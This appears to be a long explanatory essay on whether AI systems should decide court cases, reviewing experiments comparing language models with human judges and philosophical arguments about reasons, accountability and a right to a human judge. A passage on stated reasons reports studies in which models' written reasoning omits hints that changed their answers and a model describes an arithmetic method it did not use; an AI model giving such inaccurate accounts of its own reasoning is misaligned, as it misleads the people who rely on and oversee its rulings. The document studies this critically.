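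Engineers could update the machine when values change, and companies replace their language models far more often than countries replace their judges. But somebody would have to decide which new values to include, and governments and programmers might disagree. Re and Solow-Niederman add that something may be lost when engineers translate a change in values into software.

A machine might also help reveal wrongs that judges miss. Van Grunsven reports that in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect, 92% of court cases ended in the employer's favour, although the Act was meant to help disabled people find work. Software that compared rulings could have drawn attention to this pattern early. Van Grunsven tentatively suggests using AI as a sparring partner that points out where judges may be failing to see people properly. But the pattern alone doesn't establish injustice,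 so someone still has to look at the cases and recognise that employers should not have won so many of them.

Van Grunsven doubts that a machine could take this further step, because she thinks only a living being whom others can affect can perceive people properly. Her view bears on the dispute between Véliz and Semler about whether moral understanding requires feeling. But researchers could test part of this question. Much moral progress began when people who had been wronged spoke up, and judges were often slow to listen. Researchers could train a language model only on texts written before a major reform, give it the testimony of the people who later won that reform, and see whether it recognised the wrong that most judges of the time had overlooked.

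## How do AI systems decide cases compared with human judges?

Researchers have given language models some of the legal problems they had earlier given to human judges. They usually write several versions of a case, changing one feature at a time, and see whether the decisions change. If defendants of good character win more often in otherwise identical cases, their character probably affected the rulings, even if the judges sincerely say it did not.

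### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o four versions of a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case was based on a real appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the judges had to say whether they would uphold the lower court's decision. The versions differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent, the earlier rulings that courts normally follow.

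Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in an earlier run of the experiment. The judges, by contrast, had been influenced by the portrayal, and precedent had mattered less to them. Posner and Saran therefore call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning it decides by the letter of the law.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they edited, describes two of these attempts. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it directly to consider sympathy. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

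The study used one case and one model, with only about eight of the 31 judges for each version. Sympathy may also have had only a modest effect on the judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, describes it as influencing them "at the margins".

### A road accident and two states

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary problem, which 61 federal judges had already decided. Someone gives a friend a lift, and the friend is injured in an accident and sues. The court must decide which state's law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. The rule applies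 the law of the state where the accident happened, while the standard gives the judge more discretion by applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in a Czech trade magazine, gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
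| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Evidently not all language models follow the law strictly, because two of them did no better than choosing between two states at random. But the newer models from OpenAI and Google did better than their older ones, and both companies have since released more models.

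*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023) includes a summary by Holger Spamann and Daniel Klerman, who ran the original experiment. They found that judges who should have applied the open standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead, which was the usual American approach before the 1960s. That would count as a departure from the law whenever the standard pointed to the other state, which may help explain the judges' 52%. The judges also leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs, but neither they nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

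A model that scores perfectly on this problem may do worse at other legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. They got 72% of the facts right on average, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which 16 professors compared answers to 40 questions about contract law without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. But explaining contract law well is different from deciding who should win a dispute.

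### Law or justice

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied how cases are decided when a legal rule conflicts with a fair result. Their six experiments, which produced about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

The people balanced law against justice, but the models did not. When told to apply the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their stated reasons, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but remained far more rigid than the people.

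A model like this could be dangerous in either mode in the case of the tenant with the late defence. It might hold her to the deadline if instructed to follow the law, or disregard the landlord's right to rely on deadlines if instructed to be just. The danger is smaller if the law requires the court to consider fairness.

Katz has found a similar rigidity in contract disputes. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes experiments in which one party to a contract suffers real hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

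### Different models, different values

AI systems also disagree with one another. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on an old question in contract law. Suppose a supplier promises a machine to one customer, and another customer then offers more for it. The supplier could break the first contract, fully compensate the first customer and still make more money. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with this because they regard a contract as a choice between performing and paying compensation, while others regard it as a promise that the supplier ought to keep.

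GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly worked out when breach would be profitable, so they probably differed in their values rather than their arithmetic. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 points. The instruction had no effect on GPT-5.

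Rizner works for Filevine, a legal technology company that published the study as a working paper, and the models were advising a client rather than deciding a case. But the results suggest that a court system choosing a model would also be choosing a view about how seriously people should take their promises. It might not notice this if it tested the models only on questions with agreed answers.

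### Would the same case get the same ruling?

Katz and Zamir found far less variation among the models' decisions than among people's. This seems to conflict with *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models to decide each of 500 US appeals 20 times. The judges had disagreed on all of these appeals. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme kept the wording the same and used the settings that should produce the least randomness. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the appeals, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

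The difficulty of the cases may explain much of the difference. A model is likely to be consistent when its instructions point clearly to one answer, and less likely to be when good judges disagree. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, because the answers differed in how the model had weighed the arguments.

These models are now old, but the question of how to decide a finely balanced case will remain. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge, James Shull, who lost his job for tossing a coin to settle a hard custody case. In his lecture, Posner said that if a case is close enough to need a coin toss, he wants a human to toss the coin "so we can argue about it".

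A model can also give different answers to the same question when it is asked in a different way. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could completely change how a model interpreted a legal text. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of the evidence for and against a defendant affected GPT-4o's judgements of guilt and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.2's. Better prompts did not reliably remove the effect. People are also sensitive to the order of evidence, so the models share this fault with human judges.

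### Risk scores and bias

The debate about biased machines in court is older than language models. Courts in several US states have used COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

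Both sides could be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 60 people in the first group, of whom 40 reoffend, and 24 in the second, of whom 16 reoffend. Two-thirds of the people flagged in each group reoffend, so a flag is equally reliable in both. But the tool wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). Researchers have since proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can be equal on all such measures. Someone has to make the moral decision about which kind of equality matters most.

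Language models have the same problem. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured bias in several ways, including whether a model's errors were larger for some groups than others. They tested 16 models on 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, made by changing details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age.

With randomness set to its minimum, changing one of these details changed the sentence more than 15% of the time on average, and 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting were systematically biased. The biases tended to match those earlier research had found in human courts. For example, where sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately were also more biased, presumably because they had learnt the courts' prejudices. Even so, their sentences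 differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Hu and colleagues mostly tested small and medium-sized models that do not reason at length before answering, so the best current models might do better.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a small study by a high-school student, compared five models' answers with published results for people. Prestige affected most of the models less than it affected people. In earlier research, an expert witness's university had noticeably changed how likely people thought a death sentence was, but it barely changed the models' ratings. However, the models showed at least as strong a tendency as people to rate someone's character more highly merely because she was a victim. Their answers also varied worryingly between runs, with ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranging from 3 to 9 out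 of 10.

### How easily can an advocate persuade a model?

A judge has to listen to both sides without simply siding with the better speaker. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested language models on this using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the judges. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups then acted as judge.

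Each advocate argued for both sides equally often, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments should let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability by how far the results depart from this:

*persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n*

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the numbers of cases the two advocates won, and *n* is the number they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, persuadability is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

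Every model was persuadable to some degree. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on which model was the judge. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were generally harder to sway than DeepSeek's. Being hard to sway is not always a good sign, though, because it may only reflect an inability to identify the better argument.

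The main experiment did not include human judges, so it cannot show that models are easier to persuade than people. Good advocates presumably help in front of human judges too, since people pay for them. But the researchers warn in The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) that a persuadable machine would favour whoever could afford better lawyers or a more powerful AI, which in an eviction case would usually be the landlord.

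### Is departing from the rule a mistake?

GPT-5 followed the law much better than the 61 human judges did. According to Computertrends, Posner and Saran see the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a person can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students, who are as formalistic as the models, to be judges. He also argues that models learn only the "official story" of the law, because published opinions present each ruling as the product of legal reasoning and leave out much of what influenced the judge.

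The opposite view is that the models are doing what judges are supposed to do. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, summarises an article in which Zoe McCallum argues that AI knows the law thoroughly, is less biased than people, and rules the same way at any time of day. Coan and Surden (2025) point out that legal formalists since at least Jeremy Bentham have had a similar hope of limiting the influence of judges' personal views. Downes is not convinced, because people pick up on countless details of a situation that they could not name or explain.

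Posner's two experiments support his reading less than one might expect. In the war crimes case, the judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which is not the same as responding to an injustice, and a disagreeable defendant could fairly complain about it. In the accident case, the judges did not favour the sympathetic party, so compassion does not explain why they departed from the law. Some may have been using the discretion the standard gave them. Others seem to have fallen back on a familiar rule, and some made plain mistakes, according to the law school's report. The comparison with students doesn't settle much either, since students might be right where experienced judges have picked up bad habits.

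Katz and Zamir provide better evidence for Posner's view, because the law and justice actually conflicted in their experiments and people gave weight to both. But balancing the two is not always wise, since bending a clear rule for one person may be unfair to those who followed it. Departures from a rule are evidence of good judgement only if judges make them in the right cases. Researchers could test this by checking whether judges excuse a tenant who was too ill to file but not one who had booked cosmetic surgery.

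### Does the formalism come from the instructions?

The models may be formalistic partly because of what the researchers asked them to do. A prompt that sets out the facts, the precedents and the statute looks like a law exam, and a model might reasonably treat it as a request for the legally correct answer. The students may have read it the same way. Katz and Zamir's results support this explanation, since the same models stopped following the rules when told to decide based on justice.

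*The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that models are formalists by nature. Arbel asked models and people whether someone had been negligent, which in law depends on what a reasonable person would have done. Textbooks often explain this standard by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. But some models, like the people, gave more weight to whether others normally took the precaution. These models could apply ordinary social expectations when a question called for them.

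Instructions explain only part of the models' behavior, however. GPT-4o followed precedent even when Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy, and in Katz and Zamir's study such prompts helped only slightly. The models could apply rules and aim at a fair result, but they had trouble balancing the two in a single decision. Developers might be able to train this ability, and later models may already be better at it. A court should check for it before using a model. It should also treat the wording of the instructions as part of the decision, because whoever writes "follow the law" or "do justice" may decide the tenant's case in advance.

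### Correct rulings and moral agency

GPT-5's perfect score is poor evidence that it is a moral agent. If the rule is that the law of the place of the accident applies, a short script could get the answer right by looking up the place. The war crimes experiment is a little more informative because GPT-4o's decision changed when the precedent changed, so it responded to at least one kind of legal reason. But following precedent does not require understanding why it might be wrong to punish someone.

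A model's written reasons cannot fill this gap because, as Posner notes, they may not be what led to the decision. If he is right about the official story, the same is true of human judges, since a judge swayed by sympathy is unlikely to say so in her opinion.

A low score would not rule out moral agency either. The federal judges followed the law in only about half of their decisions, yet nobody doubts that they can understand right and wrong and answer for what they decide.

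## Is a correct decision enough if the machine lacks reasons of its own?

Suppose a court tested a language model on thousands of late defences and found that it ruled correctly more often than human judges. The model also wrote clear reasons for each ruling, but nobody knew whether it had ruled for those reasons. Some legal scholars would let this model decide the tenant's case. Others think this would deny her something a court owes her, even if she won.

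### Volokh's competition

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) makes the best-known case for judging a machine only by what it produces. Volokh, an American law professor, proposes a competition called the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A court might give ten cases to the program and to ten human judges. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human judge's do. It doesn't have to beat the best judge, because no court can fill every post with someone that good.

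Volokh uses persuasion as the test because experts disagree about which rulings are correct, and a single expert may find several defensible. Each member of the panel can still say whether an opinion convinced her that the result was right. If a program keeps convincing us that its rulings are correct, Volokh sees no sense in calling it a bad judge. He expects retired judges to notice manipulation because they have spent decades listening to skilled advocates.

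Volokh imagines two designs. Judge Hal contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedents. If the panel found Robby's opinions more consistent with the law, Volokh would appoint Robby, although only Hal follows rules in the ordinary sense.

An opinion might persuade the panel by leaving out the hospital's letter, so the test is reliable only if the evaluators have the whole file and time to read it. Volokh also admits that some rulings depend on predicting how a new legal rule will work, and that a panel that is poor at prediction may accept a bad rule. He replies that the panel would have the same trouble with human judges.

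### From interpreter to chief justice

Volokh would have courts promote AI in stages, as it passed a test for each job:

1. interpreting for witnesses and parties
2. writing legal arguments for lawyers
3. drafting opinions for a judge, at first to reach the result she has chosen and later proposing the result as well
4. helping to find facts, with a test based on recorded testimony where the organisers know the truth
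5. deciding ordinary cases as a judge, arbitrator or juror
6. developing the law as an appeal judge

The move from advocate to judge looks difficult because an advocate argues for whoever hires her, while a judge has to choose a result. Volokh proposes that the program write the best opinion it can for every possible result, estimate how persuasive each one is, and adopt the most persuasive. If its best opinion for granting the tenant's extension scored 0.8 for persuasiveness and its best for refusing scored 0.6, it would grant the extension.

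Volokh would let the program decide alone once judges found that they almost never needed to change its drafts. He compares this to a law firm that makes a junior lawyer a partner and stops reviewing her work. Businesses could try the program first in private arbitration. He thinks the United States would need to amend its constitutions before it could appoint robot judges.

A program of this kind would select the ruling it could defend best, which is not quite the same as deciding whether the tenant should have her extension. Volokh acknowledges the difference. He wants a robot judge to "articulate reasons supporting the decision" but does not require it to explain what led to the decision.

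### The Martian and the syntax monster

Afrouzi's thought experiment in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* is meant to show why that difference matters. The Martian lives in a deterministic universe and knows physics so well that he can work out, from the arrangement of matter, exactly what marks a human judge would have left on the page. The syntax monster lives in a universe where patterns in existing texts perfectly predict future ones, so it can work out the same judge's ruling word for word from the parties' documents and other writings. The people of each universe decide to replace their judges with these creatures.

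Suppose the ruling is that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian could truthfully answer only that particles and forces were arranged so that a human judge would have ruled this way. The monster could say only that certain patterns of words occur with certain frequencies. Neither answer gives Tom a reason why he *ought* to pay, and Afrouzi thinks he could reasonably laugh and walk off. He could do the same if a human judge's only explanation was that she had missed lunch and hungry judges tend to be harsh.

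Afrouzi objects to the creatures as judges even though they never make a mistake. We expect a judge to decide on the basis of a normative reason, one that at least tries to show what somebody should do. He would let the monster replace an economist, whose forecasts rest on causes and correlations. A newspaper could also print the monster's prediction of a critic's review, because nobody needs to know the basis for it.

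Afrouzi sets this standard very low. "There is a rule, so I must apply it" is enough of a reason, and so is a bad reason, such as a tyrant's whim. He argues that AI still fails, because every system that learns from data reaches its outputs through correlations. He would therefore also object to some existing practices, such as judges copying payment orders straight from a program.

### Afrouzi's replies to objections

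The monster's ruling contains reasons, because it reproduces everything the human judge would have written. Volokh could say that these are enough. Afrouzi replies that they played no part in the decision, and that a justification someone adds later cannot change what the decision was based on. In many disputes the law leaves several outcomes open, and one of them is right partly because a defensible procedure produced it. A human judge could supply the missing reasons by deciding each case afresh, but then the court would not need the machine. Reviewing only the appealed rulings would not solve this, because every losing party could appeal on the ground that the ruling had no real reasons behind it.

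Afrouzi's argument does not depend on machines being unconscious. He is willing to suppose that they understand every word they write and that engineers can trace each step they take. Unlike Davis, he does not rely on natural law, because he treats the demand for reasons as a legal requirement that most legal systems have adopted, and for good reason. He says that traffic lights and breathalysers impose no requirements of their own. The law requires drivers to stop at a red light, and the light supplies the fact that it is red.

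Juries are harder for Afrouzi to explain, since they deliberate in secret and give no reasons. He suggests that they decide questions of fact, which need no normative reason, or that each juror has a reason even if the jury states none. He is not sure that either reply succeeds, and is prepared to limit his argument to trials without juries. If the first reply is right, AI could also serve on a jury, which he says may not be a terrible outcome.

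### Can a system that predicts text have reasons?

Afrouzi stipulates that the syntax monster lacks reasons, so he needs a further argument to show that real AI is like the monster. He gives the example of a program that removes hate speech from social media. He thinks the program only predicts which posts a human moderator would remove, even if we say that it judges them. Better training data makes its predictions more accurate, but they are still predictions.

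As List points out, a language model may predict text partly by forming an accurate picture of the world. It might predict a judge's ruling by working out whether the tenant was able to file. Developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems, so training can involve more than predicting what people would say.

Researchers have begun to look inside models for such steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", they found an internal representation of Texas. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the intermediate step helped produce the answer. Researchers could use the same method to look for a reason for a ruling, such as a representation of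 the tenant's inability to file, and see whether removing it changed the outcome.

One of Afrouzi's own replies makes this possibility harder for him to dismiss. Critics point out that a human judge's decisions come from neurons, which don't understand right and wrong. He answers that neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, while reasoning exists at a higher level. A defender of robot judges can say that a model's reasoning also exists at a higher level than its statistics, much as List says of an agent's goals. Afrouzi thinks algorithms reduce to electronics in a way that minds do not reduce to brains, but the defender need not accept this.

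Afrouzi's low standard creates another difficulty. If applying a rule mechanically is enough, a script that rejects every late defence seems to pass, since it applies the court's deadline and predicts nobody's behaviour. This crude robot judge would then have a better claim to be deciding for a reason than a language model that had read the hospital's letter. Afrouzi could deny that the script really follows a rule, but he would need to explain what following a rule involves beyond not relying on correlations.

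### Do a model's stated reasons drive its rulings?

Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, divides the demand for an explanation into four parts. An explanation of the ruling must exist, ordinary people must be able to understand it, it must be of a kind that could justify the ruling, and the reasons it gives must have helped to cause the ruling. He gives the example of a system that learnt to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. It was usually right, but snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. He also thinks that a justification that had no effect on the decision only appears to have value.

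Language models can produce justifications of this sort. The Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when the team asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learnt to explain addition from human writing, but had developed a different method for doing it.

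In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025), another team at Anthropic, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Similarly, a robot judge might decide a case because of a stray comment in the file that this landlord is usually right, but write an opinion that discusses only the hospital stay.

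These are old models, and newer ones may disclose more of what influences their answers, but a court should not assume that they do. Despite these results, written reasoning can still affect the answer, because a model that reasons before it answers uses what it has already written as it continues. A researcher can test this by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. If she deletes the finding that the tenant was too ill to file, and the model then refuses the extension, the finding probably affected the decision. An influence that the model never wrote down is much harder to detect.

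### Judges who decide first and explain later

Volokh thinks human judges are no different in this respect. People often cannot say why they believed one witness and not another. They react first and then look for a persuasive explanation. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran later repeated with GPT-4o, for example, sympathy for the defendant influenced the federal judges, though judges seldom give that as a reason. Volokh adds that machines are easier to check, because a court can give a program the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race and clearing its memory in between, which is impossible with a human judge.

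Afrouzi answers that if human judges also lacked reasons, this would discredit human courts without strengthening the case for machines. That is true, but societies still have to settle disputes, and if neither kind of judge decided for reasons, the cheaper and more accurate one would look attractive. Afrouzi's argument therefore depends on human judges deciding for reasons at least some of the time.

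Having to give reasons can probably change a judge's decision, even when intuition came first. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify their first reaction, failed, and changed their minds. But a model might also abandon a draft ruling when it cannot find a good argument for it, and Volokh's program would do something similar whenever the opposite result scored higher. The comparison therefore depends on how often each kind of judge changes a ruling because the argument for it is weak, and researchers could measure this more easily in models than in people.

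Tasioulas accepts that human judges often fall short of the ideal. He replies that a human judge can still meet it, so the people before her can reasonably hope that she will, whereas the same hope would be misplaced with a machine. This reply holds only if he is right that machines cannot decide for the reasons they give.

### What a fair process offers the loser

Tasioulas would not be satisfied even by a machine that gave its true reasons. He starts from the rule of law, which requires officials to apply the law as announced to the public. He sees why people hope machines would do this more consistently. In one study of randomly assigned American asylum cases, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. But he distinguishes conforming to the law from complying with it, which means being guided by it, and a machine might conform perfectly without being guided by the law at all.

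He uses two doctors from Plato's *Laws* to illustrate what would be missing. The slave doctor hurries from patient to patient, prescribing what has worked before without explanation. The free doctor listens, explains the illness, and gets the patient's consent before treating them. Both might prescribe the same medicine, but only the free doctor involves patients in their own treatment.

Besides explainability, Tasioulas thinks a human judge can offer two things that a machine cannot. The first is answerability. A judge commits herself to upholding the law and to her ruling as a correct application of it, so the tenant can hold her to both commitments. The tenant might value this even if she thought the ruling was wrong. The people who designed or installed a robot judge would be answerable for that choice, but none of them would have considered the tenant's case and vouched for the ruling.

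The other is reciprocity. Citizens use their reason to follow the law, and officials use theirs to apply the same law. At a trial the parties argue their case, and by giving reasons the judge shows that she took their arguments seriously. Reciprocity differs from role-reversibility, the demand that a judge could also be the one judged.

Both values depend on what Tasioulas calls rational autonomy, the ability to step back from one's inclinations, assess one's goals and choose what to commit to. He denies that AI has it, partly because AI researchers such as Stuart Russell define intelligence as success in pursuing given goals, even pointless ones such as making paper clips. But leaving the ability to assess goals out of a definition doesn't show that machines can't have it. Rousse's observation that language models often drop correct answers under pressure is better evidence that machines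 lack this ability, though it applies only to current models.

### Avery's "hard problem"

Avery raises the possibility that a machine's ruling, however good, would not be law in the full sense. He borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between the "easy" and "hard" problems of consciousness. Bias and secrecy are "easy" problems of machine-made law because we can imagine what solving them would involve, even if it proves very difficult. The "hard" problem is whether law would keep its authority if a machine made it, and this problem would remain after engineers had solved the easy ones.

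Avery asks us to imagine two apples that look and taste the same. You see the first as food and wouldn't throw it away, but you have no sense that the second is edible or worth keeping. He suggests that a reasonable observer might conclude that the second object isn't an apple, because part of being an apple is producing those responses. Law also produces a characteristic response, a feeling that it has a claim to our respect, which the legal philosopher Donald Regan called its "halo". If a machine's rulings had no halo, perhaps they would not be law.

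Avery told members of the public about a dispute over the use of a public park. In different versions, the court decided the case alone, used AI for research, or merely approved an opinion that AI had researched and drafted, but the text of the ruling was always the same. He thinks the evidence so far suggests that law loses some of its perceived authority when a machine writes it.

This matters to a court that relies on people to obey its rulings willingly, but it is weak evidence about what law is. When people don't see a ruling as law, the fault may lie in their attitudes rather than in the ruling. Many people once had little respect for women as judges, but those women's rulings were still law. Attitudes can also change quickly. Volokh cites American polls in which 62% of people disapproved of in vitro fertilisation in 1969, and 60% approved of it by 1978.

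Avery has a better argument that does not depend on public opinion. He draws on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who holds that due process requires one person to hear another and respond to her arguments in good faith. Someone who contests a small fine in court expects the judge to listen, explain what she made of the arguments, and take responsibility for the decision. If this exchange is part of what makes a decision law, a machine could decide every case correctly and its decisions could still lack something law requires. Avery treats this as an open question.

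### Which cases need a judge with reasons?

Tasioulas does not rule out replacing judges with machines. He thinks societies have to weigh the loss of these values against gains in consistency, speed and cost, and that the balance will differ between kinds of case. A landlord claiming an undisputed debt has little need for a judge who takes responsibility for the calculation. A tenant who has waited a year for a hearing may care more about getting a quick decision than about how the court reaches it.

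The process matters more when the law leaves the result open. Suppose the tenant was seriously ill but might have managed to ask a neighbour to file for her. Two careful judges could disagree about whether to extend the deadline, and no test could show that a machine had decided correctly. If she loses, she cannot prove that the ruling was wrong and can only ask whether the court took her illness seriously. A well-written opinion does not show that it did if the machine would have ruled the same way without the hospital's letter.

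## Is there a right to be judged by a human being?

Some philosophers and lawyers think that a court owes the tenant a human judge. On their view, a robot would wrong her by judging her case, even if it weighed her illness carefully, ruled for exactly the reasons it gave, and let her stay in her home.

### Judges who could change places with the judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that machines will eventually catch the errors that only people catch today. They therefore look for a defence of human judgement that does not depend on results, and they find it in democratic equality. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

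1. In a democracy, citizens are collectively responsible for judging one another.
2. A judge should therefore be able to say that she is applying limits we have all accepted, and that someone else merely happens to be answering to them this time.
3. The person judged should be able to say that we all do the judging, and that someone else merely happens to be doing it this time.
4. Neither can say this if the judge is a machine, because a machine could never stand in the dock.
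5. So a machine should not judge people, however good its decisions are.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this condition role-reversibility. They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for the online legal journal Jotwell, connects the argument with dignity. He thinks people should be able to plead their case to someone who can feel what a prison stay or the loss of a benefit would be like.

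Real judges, however, seldom face the risk of receiving the kinds of rulings they make. A judge who owns her house can't be evicted by a landlord. A judge who rules on deportations is usually a citizen whom the state cannot deport, and a youth court judge is too old to be tried there. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that they ask only for "a meaningful sense" in which the roles could be reversed. The judge might have been born poor, and the law on rent would apply to her if she became a tenant.

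But the more loosely we interpret a judge's ability to change places with the person being judged, the harder it becomes to exclude machines. A legislature could make a robot formally subject to the law on rent, and the robot would then be about as likely to face eviction as a human judge. But only the human would suffer from losing a home. The argument therefore seems to rest more on vulnerability than on any real prospect of changing places. If we accept it, we should also want more judges who have rented their homes. The argument works best for juries, which courts draw from ordinary citizens, and the criminal jury is Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example.

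Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because it serves other aims, which AI judges might achieve in a different way. He is generally critical of robot judges, having argued that they lack reasons for their rulings. One aim of role-reversibility might be to stop judges from treating tenants as a lower class of people. A human judge may need to keep in mind that she could be a tenant herself, but a machine doesn't belong to a class that it could favour. This reply fails if role-reversibility is valuable in itself, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson maintain.

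In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility encourages mercy, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A court could program a machine to shorten one sentence in ten, but we would hardly call this mercy, because nobody would have looked at an offender who deserved the full sentence and decided to spare him part of it. It is less clear why a robot that could do both would be incapable of mercy.

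### Bearing the moral weight

In her 2026 article *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that letting AI make decisions such as imposing a life sentence or refusing to pay for life-saving treatment degrades the people affected, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. She says it denies them what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents.

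Susienka thinks that showing this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, which involves more than taking the blame if it is wrong. A judge does this when she endorses the sentence as her own judgement about this defendant, understands what it will do to his life, and feels the seriousness of imposing it. An official who reads out a machine's sentence does none of this. Sending everyone to the same machine would treat them alike, but Susienka says it would still leave each of them unrecognised.

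She also objects that AI judges people as members of groups, for example by their postcode or their parents' conduct, when each person deserves a judgement about their own case. This objection is fair when applied to a risk score, but weaker when applied to a language model that reads the tenant's file. Human judges also rely on what usually happens when they decide whom to believe.

Jurors who vote to convict have to live with having helped send someone to prison, and they can bear this partly because they share the burden. If a robot without a conscience were one of the twelve jurors, it would vote without sharing that burden. The other jurors might also start to treat its vote as the expert one and their own as a formality. But even humans can share responsibility too widely. Susienka warns that a community may spread it so thinly that nobody acknowledges having any.

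Many human judges also fail to appreciate what their rulings mean for the people affected. A judge with forty evictions to hear before lunch may give little thought to each tenant. If a tenant has a right to a judge who appreciates what the ruling means for her, this judge violates it too. Her right is then to a certain kind of attention, and having a human judge is necessary but not sufficient for it. Susienka could accept this and reply that people can at least give such attention, even if they often don't.

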